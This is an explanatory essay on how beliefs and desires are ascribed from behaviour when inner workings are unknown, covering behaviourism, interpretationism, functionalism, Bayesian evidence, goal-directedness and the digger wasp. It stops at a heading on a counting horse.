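# Ascribing beliefs and desires from behaviour when the inner workings are unknown

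## What it is to ascribe a belief or desire from behaviour

People explain and predict one another's actions by ascribing beliefs and desires. A woman steps out of her house, looks at the sky, goes back in and comes out with an umbrella, and her neighbour concludes that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The neighbour can then predict that she is likely to take in the washing, or to look surprised if the afternoon is sunny. The neighbour doesn't need to know anything about her brain to do this. People made ascriptions like this for thousands of years before anyone knew what brains do. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, but he wrote perceptively about why people act as they do.

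Philosophers of mind ask what we claim when we ascribe a belief or desire from behaviour, and what would justify that claim. Their answers matter most when a thing's inner workings are unknown or very unlike ours, as with some animals, some machines and some imaginary creatures that philosophers have invented as test cases.

In this field, an attitude is a mental state directed at a way things are or might be. An ascription is the claim that a particular creature or system has an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) divides an ascription into a subject, an attitude and a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else fears or doubts the same thing. Belief and desire are the standard pair of attitudes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025)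 illustrates them with believing that 2+2=4 and wanting Australia to win the Ashes, and gives each a numerical counterpart, credence for belief and utility for desire. An unsatisfied desire, unlike a false belief, is not a mistake.

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. The woman believes that she owns an umbrella even while she is asleep. In this respect a belief resembles a disposition such as solubility, which salt has even while it is dry in its packet. A behavioural disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise, so the behaviour a neighbour sees reflects only a small sample of the woman's dispositions. The neighbour sees none of her architecture, which is the internal organisation that produces her behaviour. It consists of the parts, what they store and how they interact.

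### Evidence and constitution

Almost everyone accepts that behaviour is evidence for attitudes, but philosophers disagree about whether having the right dispositions is all there is to having them. The difference is easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the step from the first claim to the second as short and in some ways appealing, because people learn words like "believe" and "desire" in close connection with what others do in particular circumstances. If we learn these words and check their use through behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that they are about behaviour.

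The example of polio shows why the step needs an argument. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in *Brains and Behaviour*, a paper he read in December 1961. Once researchers had traced polio to a virus, doctors said that certain patients with every symptom, but without the virus, had turned out not to have polio. The symptoms were good evidence of the disease, but having them was never the same as having it. One could object that the doctors had changed the meaning of the word. Putnam replied that doctors before the discovery used to say that they believed a virus caused polio. If "polio" had then meant the symptoms, those doctors would have been wrong, since some cases with the symptoms had other causes, but common sense holds that they were right.

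In other cases, discoveries about inner workings could not overturn the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains dispositions using the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. If she would run one when rested and trying, she is a six-minute miler, whatever a physiologist found in her muscles.

Is believing that it will rain more like having polio or more like being able to run a mile in six minutes? If it is like having polio, someone could in principle look inside the woman with the umbrella and discover that she never believed anything, even though she behaved exactly as the neighbour thought. That discovery would be a defeater, which removes the support that evidence gave to a claim without changing the evidence itself. If believing is like being able to run the mile, findings about her inner workings matter only for what they show about what she would do.

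Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, a doctoral thesis on interpreting other minds, sorts philosophers by whether they think a being must have particular sorts of internal organisation to count as a thinker. Those who think so can still accept behaviour as strong enough evidence to make belief in another mind reasonable, but they deny that behaviour alone could ever guarantee that the mind exists. Cameron also considers a case in which, as a matter of natural law, only carbon-based creatures can produce behaviour complicated enough to warrant ascribing thought. Such behaviour would then be an infallible sign of a certain kind of interior. The concept of thought might still require nothing of the interior, in which case a silicon thinker would be impossible in our world but not contradictory. So even perfectly reliable behavioural evidence would not settle what it is to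 have a belief or desire.

### Five positions

Logical behaviourists hold that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and tendencies to behave. According to Putnam, the Vienna positivists of about 1930 borrowed the idea from logicians, who had shown how to treat numbers as constructions out of sets. The positivists proposed to treat mental events as constructions out of actual and possible behaviour. Carl Hempel claimed that every meaningful psychological statement translates into statements about physical behaviour, and Gilbert Ryle is the best-known later behaviourist of this kind. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Janet, whose desire for ice cream amounts to a tendency to seek it out, all else being equal. On this view, ascribing the desire to Janet is only a claim about how she tends to behave, so her unknown inner workings cannot count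 for or against it.

Interpretationists hold that a system has attitudes if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett, a leading interpretationist along with Donald Davidson, emphasises prediction. For him, a believer is anything whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Davidson emphasises language, and imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language and has to work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time. Both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, with no fact to decide between them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that on this view it is not directly relevant whether a system has inner states of a certain kind. Cameron points out that an interpretationist could identify a particular belief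 with some brain state, which, if the proposal works, would allow beliefs to cause actions. The state would still count as a belief only because of what in the surroundings produces it, what behaviour it could lead to, and how one can therefore interpret the person.

Dispositionalists hold that to have an attitude is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone who desires that P is disposed to do what would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true, and someone who believes that P is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call this kind of view narrow because it leaves out conscious experience, and they count Ruth Barcan Marcus as another defender. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide version, on which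 a believer is also disposed to feel certain things, such as surprise on finding that P is false. He would count a creature with all of the outward dispositions and none of the experiences as a borderline believer. Neither version requires a particular architecture, but the wide one includes dispositions to feel, which an outside observer cannot directly observe.

Commonsense functionalists, such as David Armstrong and David Lewis, hold that attitudes are inner states that fill the causal roles everyday psychology assigns to beliefs and desires. For example, seeing dark clouds typically causes the belief that it will rain. Together with a desire to stay dry, that belief typically causes an intention to take an umbrella, and in candid conversation it leads the person to say that rain is coming. What the state is made of does not matter, just as a hard drive may be plastic or steel, magnetic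 or optical, as long as it does the right things when connected to a computer. On this view, anyone who ascribes a belief to a creature of unknown architecture makes a modest assumption about that architecture, which is that some inner state fills the belief's causal role.

Representationalists hold that to have an attitude is to have an inner representation with the right content and the right use. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an internal "language of thought", which the system must be able to use in drawing inferences and working out how to get what it wants. Fred Dretske started from simpler systems that have the function of tracking the world, like the internal magnets that guide certain marine bacteria towards deep, oxygen-poor water. He did not credit the bacteria with full beliefs, because they lack both associative learning and an integrated set of such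 systems. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), whose author prefers dispositionalism, describes representationalism as probably the dominant model in recent academic philosophy. If representationalism is correct, not knowing a creature's architecture means not knowing something essential to its attitudes, and behavioural evidence supports an ascription only by making it likely that the right representations exist.

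These positions overlap. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts Dennett as a functionalist too. One can also think of a dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines belief by its effects and not its typical causes.

### Why simple behaviourism failed

Logical behaviourism has few defenders today, and the reasons it failed shaped the positions that replaced it. The most damaging objection, which Roderick Chisholm made in 1957, is that statements about beliefs cannot be translated into statements about behaviour alone. The belief that it will rain disposes a person to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. Any description of what she would do therefore has to mention her other beliefs and her desires, which the behaviourist had promised to translate away. Lewis later proposed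 a possible repair, which is to define the whole network of mental terms together by the pattern they jointly form, but by the time philosophers widely discussed this method, the older behaviourism had largely gone out of fashion.

A related difficulty is that people can hide what they believe. A liar who insists that it is raining is disposed to say so without believing it. Someone can also hold a belief without being disposed to express it, like the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. A behaviourist can answer that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed. But he would do so only if he noticed the change, believed it was real and stopped being afraid, so the behaviourist's answer still depends on mental states.

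Behaviourists have trouble treating mental states as causes, as the case of an actor shows. Braddon-Mitchell describes a man called Brad who behaves jealously at the least provocation. He might do so because he feels jealous or because he is practising for a part in a Jacobean tragedy, and these are rival explanations of the same behaviour. But if Brad's jealousy is just his tendency to behave this way, it cannot cause that tendency, because nothing causes itself. The behaviourist can reply that an actor has different dispositions, since he would stop performing if the play were cancelled. This distinguishes Brad the actor from Brad the jealous man, but it does not show how jealousy could cause the tendency.

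Putnam's own example goes further. His "super-spartans" are a community whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they do not wince or scream, and if they mention it at all they do so in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist might reply that their children presumably still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born fully acculturated, already speaking the adult language and sharing the adults' views about showing pain. He then removes the verbal reports too. In what he calls the X-world, people pretend not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to, while privately thinking that in another minute they will scream and disgrace the family. If pain were a construction out of behaviour, these people would have none, yet the story describes them as being in pain and does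 not seem to contradict itself.

A behaviourist may object that nobody could ever test such a story. Putnam answered that there could be tests other than overt behaviour. Suppose that scientists detect waves from human brains, and a fairly simple scheme decodes them into coherent English that matches what people are thinking. If the same scheme works on the X-worlders and yields complaints about pain, the best explanation is that they are in pain. Putnam added that further evidence from inside the brain could overturn this conclusion. Scientists might find a second kind of wave, only in X-worlders, that decodes into gloating about how well they have fooled the visitors from Earth.

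The X-worlders example concerns pain, which is a sensation, and its lesson for beliefs and desires is limited. The X-worlders hide their pain because of what they believe about disgrace and what they want for their families. Putnam concluded that pain leads to behaviour only in the context of a person's beliefs, desires and ideology. The example therefore counts against tying any one mental state to a fixed list of behaviours. It counts much less against the idea that a person's attitudes, taken together, depend on all of the person's dispositions, which is close to what interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists defend.

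### Whether being interpretable is enough

Interpretationists disagree about whether being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them. Pure interpretationism is the view that it is, while supplemented interpretationism is the view that it is sufficient only when certain background conditions hold. William Child drew this distinction in 1994, and Cameron takes it up, as do Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

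One reason to add conditions is that some pure versions of the theory would credit a thermometer, which responds reliably to its surroundings, with beliefs and desires. Dennett avoids this by requiring that the ascription explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. That condition compares explanations and doesn't directly restrict what is inside the system. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, shows how an interpretationist could make room for conditions that do. In Byrne's formulation, a subject believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being, would be disposed to ascribe that belief. The Interpreter cannot start out knowing the subject's attitudes, since that would make the theory trivial, but she can know facts beyond behaviour. Perhaps we would withdraw the ascription, however convincing the behaviour,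 if we discovered that someone was a hollow shell controlled from Mars. If so, Byrne suggests, we can let the Interpreter know about it.

We rarely have to choose between the two versions in everyday life. We do in the limiting cases, such as the body controlled from Mars or a machine that looks up every answer in a table, where the behaviour matches a person's in every circumstance and only its source is strange. Observing more behaviour cannot help, since the cases stipulate that it would be the same. Cameron, who defends the pure view, accepts that beings of both kinds would be thinkers and argues that the contrary intuition is unreliable. A supplemented interpretationist can deny that they are thinkers, but then has to state which background condition fails and why it belongs to the concept of belief.

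The condition might be purely negative. Ned Block argues that certain kinds of information processing cannot amount to thought, whatever behaviour they produce, and warns against trying to specify the kind that thought does require. Cameron still classes Block with those who make thought depend on internal organisation. By the same standard, a supplemented interpretationist who rules out certain inner workings no longer treats internal organisation as wholly irrelevant, as the original theory did. In practice this may matter little, because the neighbour can still ascribe beliefs to the woman with the umbrella without first checking that nobody on Mars is moving her arms, as long as the neighbour would reconsider on learning that somebody was.

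## A coffee drinker and a pocket calculator: how successful prediction becomes evidence

If the woman with the umbrella takes in her washing, as her neighbour predicted, the neighbour has some reason to think she believes it will rain. But some correct predictions are no evidence of beliefs or desires. Someone who says that an apple wants to reach the ground can correctly predict that it will drop when its stem breaks, but that gives us no reason to think apples have desires. To see why the woman's case is different, we need to ask what kind of success the prediction was and what else would have led us to expect it.

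### Three tests of a good explanation

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare the apple with a person who buys a cup of coffee. They propose three tests to spell out what interpretationists mean by explaining behaviour well. Accuracy is whether a hypothesis's predictions come true often enough. Power is whether the hypothesis yields predictions in many different circumstances, which one must be able to specify without relying on the hypothesis itself. Tractability is how easily one can work out the predictions. A hypothesis has to do well enough on all three taken together, and what counts as well enough may depend on the alternatives.

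Suppose a friend explains the purchase by the person's desire for coffee and her belief that buying a cup is the best way to get it. The friend can quickly predict that she will probably turn down another after several cups, and that she may well want one again tomorrow morning. The friend can tell how much coffee she has had, and what time it is, without first knowing what she wants. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately and cover far more of it, including the exact movement of her hand, but nobody could use it to find out whether she would like a coffee. Lederman and Mahowald hold that explaining her behaviour by beliefs and desires is so much easier that it makes up for the loss in accuracy and scope.

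The apple's supposed desire is just as easy to apply, but it fails the test of power. Nobody can specify when the apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. If we add that apples start wanting to fall when they are ripe, the hypothesis yields predictions, but many of them are wrong, since gales bring down unripe apples and ripe ones stay on a high shelf. If we suppose instead that the apple always wants to fall and drops as soon as nothing holds it, the desire is only gravity under another name, with less detail. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that a falling stone follows a parabola, and that a desire to reach the ground gives no reason to expect that curve over any other path.

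Even perfect accuracy does not support an ascription that has no power to predict anything new. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) supposes that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This implies that the lectern will stay put, and it always does. But everyone already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit that behaviour. Astrologers have similar success when they word a prophecy so vaguely that almost any outcome would confirm it.

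Some cases lie in between. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician therefore advised protecting an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. The ascription helped someone decide what to do, though only within a narrow range of situations.

A person can pass the tests without always acting on beliefs and desires, because enough of their behaviour fits. Lederman and Mahowald mention shivering and digestion, where explanations by belief and desire don't apply, and speech errors and invented memories, where they give the wrong result. They add that people can be wrong about whether an explanation is good. An ancient animist may have been satisfied with the explanation that an apple falls because it wants to, but it was a bad explanation even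 then.

### Jackson and Pettit's argument

For interpretationists, a good enough explanation in terms of attitudes settles that the attitudes are there. Commonsense functionalists need a further step, because for them behaviour is only evidence that inner states fill the right roles. Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, supply that step. "Folk psychology" is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of reasoning back and forth between people's situations, their beliefs and desires, and their behaviour. Jackson and Pettit were defending it against eliminativists, who take seriously the possibility that science will show that nobody has beliefs. Their argument has two premises:

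1. If a creature has states that fill the roles everyday psychology assigns to beliefs and desires, it has beliefs and desires.
2. Our success in predicting one another shows that people have states that fill those roles.

It follows that people have beliefs and desires.

The premise that filling the roles is enough is a claim about what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. According to Jackson and Pettit, our everyday practice implicitly defines beliefs and desires entirely by what they do. They apply the same standard to the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it does not satisfy the theory.

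The premise about predictive success is an empirical claim. Suppose a manager tells a colleague on Monday that Thursday's meeting has moved to another building. On Thursday she turns up there, by bicycle because the buses are on strike. The manager could not have predicted her route, but he predicted where she would end up. Unless her arrival was a coincidence, something in her must have kept the information until Thursday and combined it with her wish to attend. So many predictions of this kind succeed in everyday life that coincidence is not a serious explanation.

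Critics can accept that people have states filling these roles and still reject the argument, because they deny that this is enough for belief or desire. Fodor would also require the right inner representations, and Schwitzgebel would also require the right conscious experiences before calling something a clear case of belief. For these critics, predictive success establishes only part of what we ascribe, and the rest requires other evidence.

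Jackson and Pettit agree with their opponents that everyday psychology is a theory, and that any theory could be radically mistaken. But they think the evidence that people satisfy this theory is "peculiarly strong", because the theory is only about roles. They use the example of a pocket calculator to help explain why.

### The calculator in numbers

Most people who own a calculator don't know how it works. They type 27 + 45, read 72 on the display, and assume that the machine stores the numbers they type and adds them. How strongly does the right answer support that assumption?

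Suppose the only rival hypothesis is that the display shows a random number from 00 to 99. The number 72 is practically certain to appear if the calculator stores and adds, but has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing if the display is random. The answer therefore favours storing over the random display by about 100 to 1, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (Sober, 2000) defines the likelihood of a hypothesis as the probability of the observations if the hypothesis is true, and distinguishes this from the probability that the hypothesis is true given the observations.

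To get from one to the other, we also need to know how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A sceptical owner might begin by thinking that storing is a thousand times less probable than a random display, which gives prior odds of 1 to 1,000. Each correct sum multiplies the odds by 100, so the first brings them to 1 to 10, the second to 10 to 1 in favour of storing, and the third to 1,000 to 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the theorem, also gives the rule in logarithms, so that one adds instead of multiplying. On a scale of powers of ten, the owner starts at −3 and adds 2 for each correct sum, reaching +3 after three.

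Mistakes are also evidence. Suppose the storing hypothesis allows a 1 per cent chance of a fault, in which case each of the 99 wrong numbers is equally likely to appear. A correct answer then favours storing over the random display by 99 to 1, and a wrong answer favours the random display by the same ratio, so one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. A calculator that gets nineteen sums out of twenty right still leaves very little doubt.

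The same arithmetic shows the advantage of leaving the mechanism open. Suppose the owner divides the prior odds for storing among three possible mechanisms, giving 0.6 to silicon chips, 0.3 to electrical relays and 0.1 to gears, against 1,000 for the random display. All three mechanisms would give the same answers, so three correct sums multiply each mechanism's figure by a million. The odds become 600 to 300 to 100 to 1. The owner can now be almost certain that the machine stores numbers somehow, but silicon is still only twice as probable as relays, because correct sums equally support every mechanism that would produce them.

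Claiming only that the calculator stores what one types is therefore less risky than claiming that it does so in silicon. Opening the case and finding relays would refute only the claim about silicon. The claim about storing is at least as probable, because it is true whenever the claim about silicon is true. Jackson and Pettit's defence of beliefs depends on the same advantage. The claim that something fills the role of belief gets the full support of everyday predictions, whatever that something turns out to be, whereas the claim that beliefs are sentences in the brain needs evidence about brains.

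### Where the human case is less tidy

We know how many numbers the calculator's display can show, so we can work out how improbable a lucky answer is. We have no such list of the things a person might do. Chess is a partial exception because the rules fix the available moves. Dennett observes that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Suppose that 36 moves are legal and that an opponent who wants to win is equally likely to choose any of six. If she plays one of the six, this favours the hypothesis that she wants to win over the hypothesis that she is moving at random by 6 to 1. Four such moves favour it by about 1,300 to 1, even though nobody predicted any of them exactly. Much everyday prediction is similarly coarse. Dennett notes that we cannot foresee exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but we may be very confident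 that a particular trader will not buy shares in utilities today.

We can also adjust ascriptions after seeing the behaviour. If the coffee drinker walks past the café, her friend supposes that she had coffee at home or is late for work, rather than concluding that she has no beliefs or desires. This is often reasonable, but an explanation that he could have adjusted to fit anything she did would be no better than the one about the lectern. The probability that she would walk past, given only that she has some beliefs and desires, is an average over all the combinations she might have, weighted by how plausible each one is. The more freely her friend can choose among them, the less her behaviour supports the claim that she has beliefs and desires at all.

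Dennett describes rules that limit this freedom. We assume that people believe the truths that their experience has made available and that matter to their interests, and that they have basic desires such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. To ascribe a false belief or a bizarre desire, we need a special explanation of how the person came to have it. If a man watches someone load a gun and then says he did not know it was loaded, hardly anyone will believe him. Likewise, if the coffee drinker walks past once, her friend is not free to suppose on that basis alone that she thinks coffee is poisonous.

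Multiplying the likelihood ratios also assumes that each success is independent evidence. This was reasonable for the random display, which draws a new number each time. It is less reasonable when the same person buys the same coffee on twenty mornings, because after the first few, almost any hypothesis about her would predict the rest. Twenty successes in twenty different situations would be much stronger evidence, which is one reason to want power as well as accuracy.

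Tractability does not appear in the odds rule, because being easy to work out does not make a prediction more probable. Its value as evidence is indirect, since people can test only the predictions they manage to work out. An interpretationist can give tractability a larger role, because on that view attitudes depend on what makes a good explanation, and ease of use helps make an explanation good.

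### The objection from epicycles

Scientists have often made good predictions by supposing things that do not exist. In the second century AD, Ptolemy had to explain why planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. In his models a planet travels round a small circle, an epicycle, while the centre of that circle travels round a larger one. Astronomers relied on these models for well over a thousand years, yet there are no epicycles. Perhaps beliefs and desires also help us make good predictions but do not exist.

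Jackson and Pettit reply that astronomers posited epicycles as things with a definite nature, so later astronomers could discover that nothing of that kind existed in the heavens. Everyday psychology, as Jackson and Pettit understand it, posits only that something fills certain roles. Discovering the nature of what fills them therefore cannot show that there are no beliefs.

This reply fits the Ptolemy of the *Planetary Hypotheses*, which he wrote after his mathematical treatise, the *Almagest*. Hullmeine (2024), in *Ptolemy's Cosmology in Greek and Arabic*, describes how Ptolemy looked there for a physical explanation of his models and considered both nested spheres and sawn-off pieces of spheres. He compared a planet to the heart of a bird, where the impulse to move originates, and the spheres to the limbs that carry the movement out. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell, however,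 thought that the best ancient astronomers did not believe in the material existence of epicycles, and that Ptolemy spoke of the celestial spheres as imaginary. Feke, in *Ptolemy's Mathematical Realism*, reports that scholars have debated for decades whether Ptolemy meant his models as mathematical fictions, and argues that he believed the mathematical objects were real.

If Whewell was right, epicycles no longer serve as an example for the original objection, because astronomers who never thought that epicycles existed were not mistaken about their existence. But a critic could then suggest that beliefs, too, are only aids to calculation. The reply about definite natures does not answer this, so Jackson and Pettit would have to return to the causal part of their argument. The calculator could not reliably have displayed 72 unless something in it stored the 27 while its owner typed 45. Similarly,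 the colleague would not have gone to the right building on Thursday unless something in her had retained what she heard on Monday.

Modern astronomy offers some support for Jackson and Pettit's distinction. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the epicycle reproduces the effect of the Earth's yearly motion round the sun. An astronomer who claimed only that something with a yearly cycle makes these planets appear to loop would have been right. The mistake was to claim that it was a circle carrying the planet.

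But the yearly motion belonged to the astronomers' own planet, not to the one they were watching. Commonsense functionalists leave open what beliefs are made of, but they do say that beliefs are inside the believer. This small commitment about the nature of beliefs could turn out to be wrong in a similar way, for instance if someone's body contained only a receiver for instructions from Mars, a case that Jackson and Pettit themselves consider.

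### When chance is not the only rival

The figure of 1,000 to 1 compared storing only with a random display. Suppose the shop's demonstration model comes with a leaflet of sample sums and shows the leaflet's answers in order, whatever anyone types. On those sums, this device and a real calculator give identical answers, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a customer could work through three hundred of them without changing the odds. One sum of the customer's own choosing would be stronger evidence, because the device would then show the right answer only by luck.

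Sober therefore describes evidence as favouring one hypothesis over another, given certain background assumptions. It is never enough that an observation fits a hypothesis. He takes this point from the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that, given the right background knowledge, a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black. Similarly, a correct exam answer can count against the hypothesis that the student understood the question. One would expect a student who understood it to answer correctly, but an answer that matches the official solution word for word is much more probable if the student had seen the solution.

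Behaviour that seems to come from beliefs and desires might come from some other mechanism. The coffee drinker might go into the café each morning out of pure habit, triggered by the sight of its door. Her friend can test whether it is habit or a desire for coffee by finding out what she does when the two explanations predict different behaviour. On a day when she knows the coffee machine is broken, she will walk on to the next café if she is acting on a desire for coffee, but turn in at the usual door if she is acting on habit.

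Orseau and colleagues worked out a general comparison of this sort. They treat a system as something that receives inputs and returns outputs, and they describe it in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that maps its inputs and past outputs directly to what it does next. As an agent, it chooses whatever would best serve some goal, with occasional lapses. They begin with even odds and then apply Bayes' rule to the behaviour alone:

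probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed behaviour across all the agents considered, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and D is the same average across devices. Averaging penalises any set of hypotheses that could fit almost any behaviour, which was the flaw in the explanation of the lectern.

They tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moved one square at a time. Viewed as a device, the triangle responded only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices, including one that follows walls. Viewed as an agent, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. Some paths fitted a device better, and others fitted an agent better. A triangle that changed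 its goal partway could still count as an agent, as long as it did so rarely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines the related question of how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal.

The result depends on which devices one allows. Suppose one includes every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs consist of a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, so they match an agent's behaviour exactly. The evidence for an agent then cannot exceed a fixed limit, however long one watches, because describing the agent as a device adds at most the length of that procedure to the description. If one instead penalises devices for their computing time but does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. A commonsense functionalist might add that a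 program containing a goal and a procedure for pursuing it is hardly a rival to the ascription of beliefs and desires, since it may well contain the states that fill those roles.

McGregor and Chrisley argue that explaining certain systems by beliefs and goals is the most rational way to understand them, even for a theorist with no everyday intuitions about minds. Roughly, these are systems for which the theorist can make good use of expectations about longer-term behaviour. The coffee drinker is one, because her friend doesn't know which street she will take but knows that she will probably end up with a cup of coffee.

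Even so, an explanation by goals can do better than simple alternatives without revealing separate inner states that fill the roles of belief and desire. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The short description is better for many purposes, but it leaves open whether anything in the network plays the part that a desire to win plays in a person. This gives some reason to doubt Jackson and Pettit's claim that predictive success shows that the roles are filled. To support that claim fully, the successes must also be evidence that the system does not produce the right behaviour in some other way.

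With other people, our knowledge of shared ancestry can help us judge what produces their behaviour. Sober considers someone who knows that a certain mental state produces a behaviour in her own case, and who sees a relative behave in the same way. A different mechanism might produce the behaviour in the relative. But if both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor who had the mental state, evolution could have produced just one mechanism, whereas two different mechanisms would require at least two changes. Sober shows that her own case then favours the same mental state in the relative over the alternative, assuming that descendants tend to resemble their ancestors, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that lines of descent evolve independently after they split.

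This evidence does not come from the relative's behaviour alone, and Sober does not claim to know how strong it is. The advantage could disappear if we discovered that different neural machinery produced the behaviour in the two people. The argument also does not help against an eliminativist, because it starts from a person who already knows she has the mental state in question.

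## A digger wasp and a counting horse: how further evidence changes an ascription

An ascription can fit everything a creature has done so far and still turn out to be wrong when circumstances change. Two standard examples are a wasp that seemed to check her burrow for a reason and a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In each case, someone changed one detail of the situation, and the animal did something that its supposed beliefs and desires gave no reason to expect. People had to abandon most of what they had ascribed to the horse. The wasp's case is less clear, because the writers who made her famous relied on an incomplete account of the evidence.

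### The wasp at her burrow

Most philosophers know the wasp from a passage that Dean Wooldridge, an American engineer, published in 1963. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) reprints the passage and traces its origins. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. She lays her eggs beside the cricket, closes the burrow and flies away for good. When the grubs hatch, they have fresh food. An observer would naturally suppose that she wants a safe place for her eggs and goes in first because she doesn't know whether the burrow is clear.

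But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. If someone moves it again, she checks again. According to Wooldridge, this once happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. If she had been going in to find out whether the burrow was clear, one visit should have been enough. Wooldridge compared her behaviour to computer subroutines that run whenever certain inputs appear.

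Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and computers, quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. Dennett used the story for thirty years. In a 1984 book on free will, he considered the worry that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Peter Carruthers concluded in 2004 that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal and no beliefs about what each step contributes to it. All three writers ascribed less to the wasp than had first seemed reasonable, because of one further observation.

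### What the observers saw

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre invented the test and described it in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and every other wasp he tried in her colony was just as persistent. In a second colony of the same species, some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in another place, the wasps behaved like the first colony every time. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were the normal ones. He didn't explain why, but it suited his view that God had given each species fixed instincts.

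Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a popular 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Its paragraph on Fabre's forty trials also mentions a different result that George and Elizabeth Peckham obtained in America. Their wasp dragged her grasshopper straight in after about four repeats on two of the test days, and after seven on the last. Wooldridge left out both this result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

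Later studies also had mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends studied a related species that hunts caterpillars and got up to twenty repeats before a wasp changed her behaviour. Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from another species in 1959. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places around the entrance, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

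The repeated visits may also have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. This can't be the whole explanation, because wasps of the same species that turned round above ground repeated the visit about as often. Brockmann thought the wasps went back in because of the danger that prey would get stuck in the nest. Teschner mentioned parasites, which could make it worth looking inside again. A person whose shopping kept moving off the doorstep might also look round the house more than once before carrying it in.

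After Keijzer's review, Fabre's forty trials no longer support the general claim that digger wasps are trapped in a fixed routine. But the review does not restore the original ascription. A wasp that stops checking after five visits may have learned that the burrow is clear, or her tendency to go in may have worn off with repetition, and twelve of Brockmann's wasps never stopped checking.

Other experiments are more relevant to whether a wasp has anything like a belief about her nest. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at once, and visited each without a caterpillar before bringing more food. Baerends and his wife replaced the burrows with plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. How much food a wasp brought depended on what she had found on her visit, and the effect lasted through that day and even the next. So these wasps pick up information about a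 nest and use it later. But they were a different species from Fabre's, and the visit studied was not the one a wasp makes just before she drags in her prey.

Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to people partly because the experimenter seems to gain complete control of the wasp. In a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, viewers usually saw moving objects as alive, but not when they could start the display themselves. If this explains the story's appeal, there is reason to distrust that appeal. An animal that is easy to control may still have goals, just as a friend does even though anyone can make him reach for his phone by ringing it.

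### The horse that answered questions

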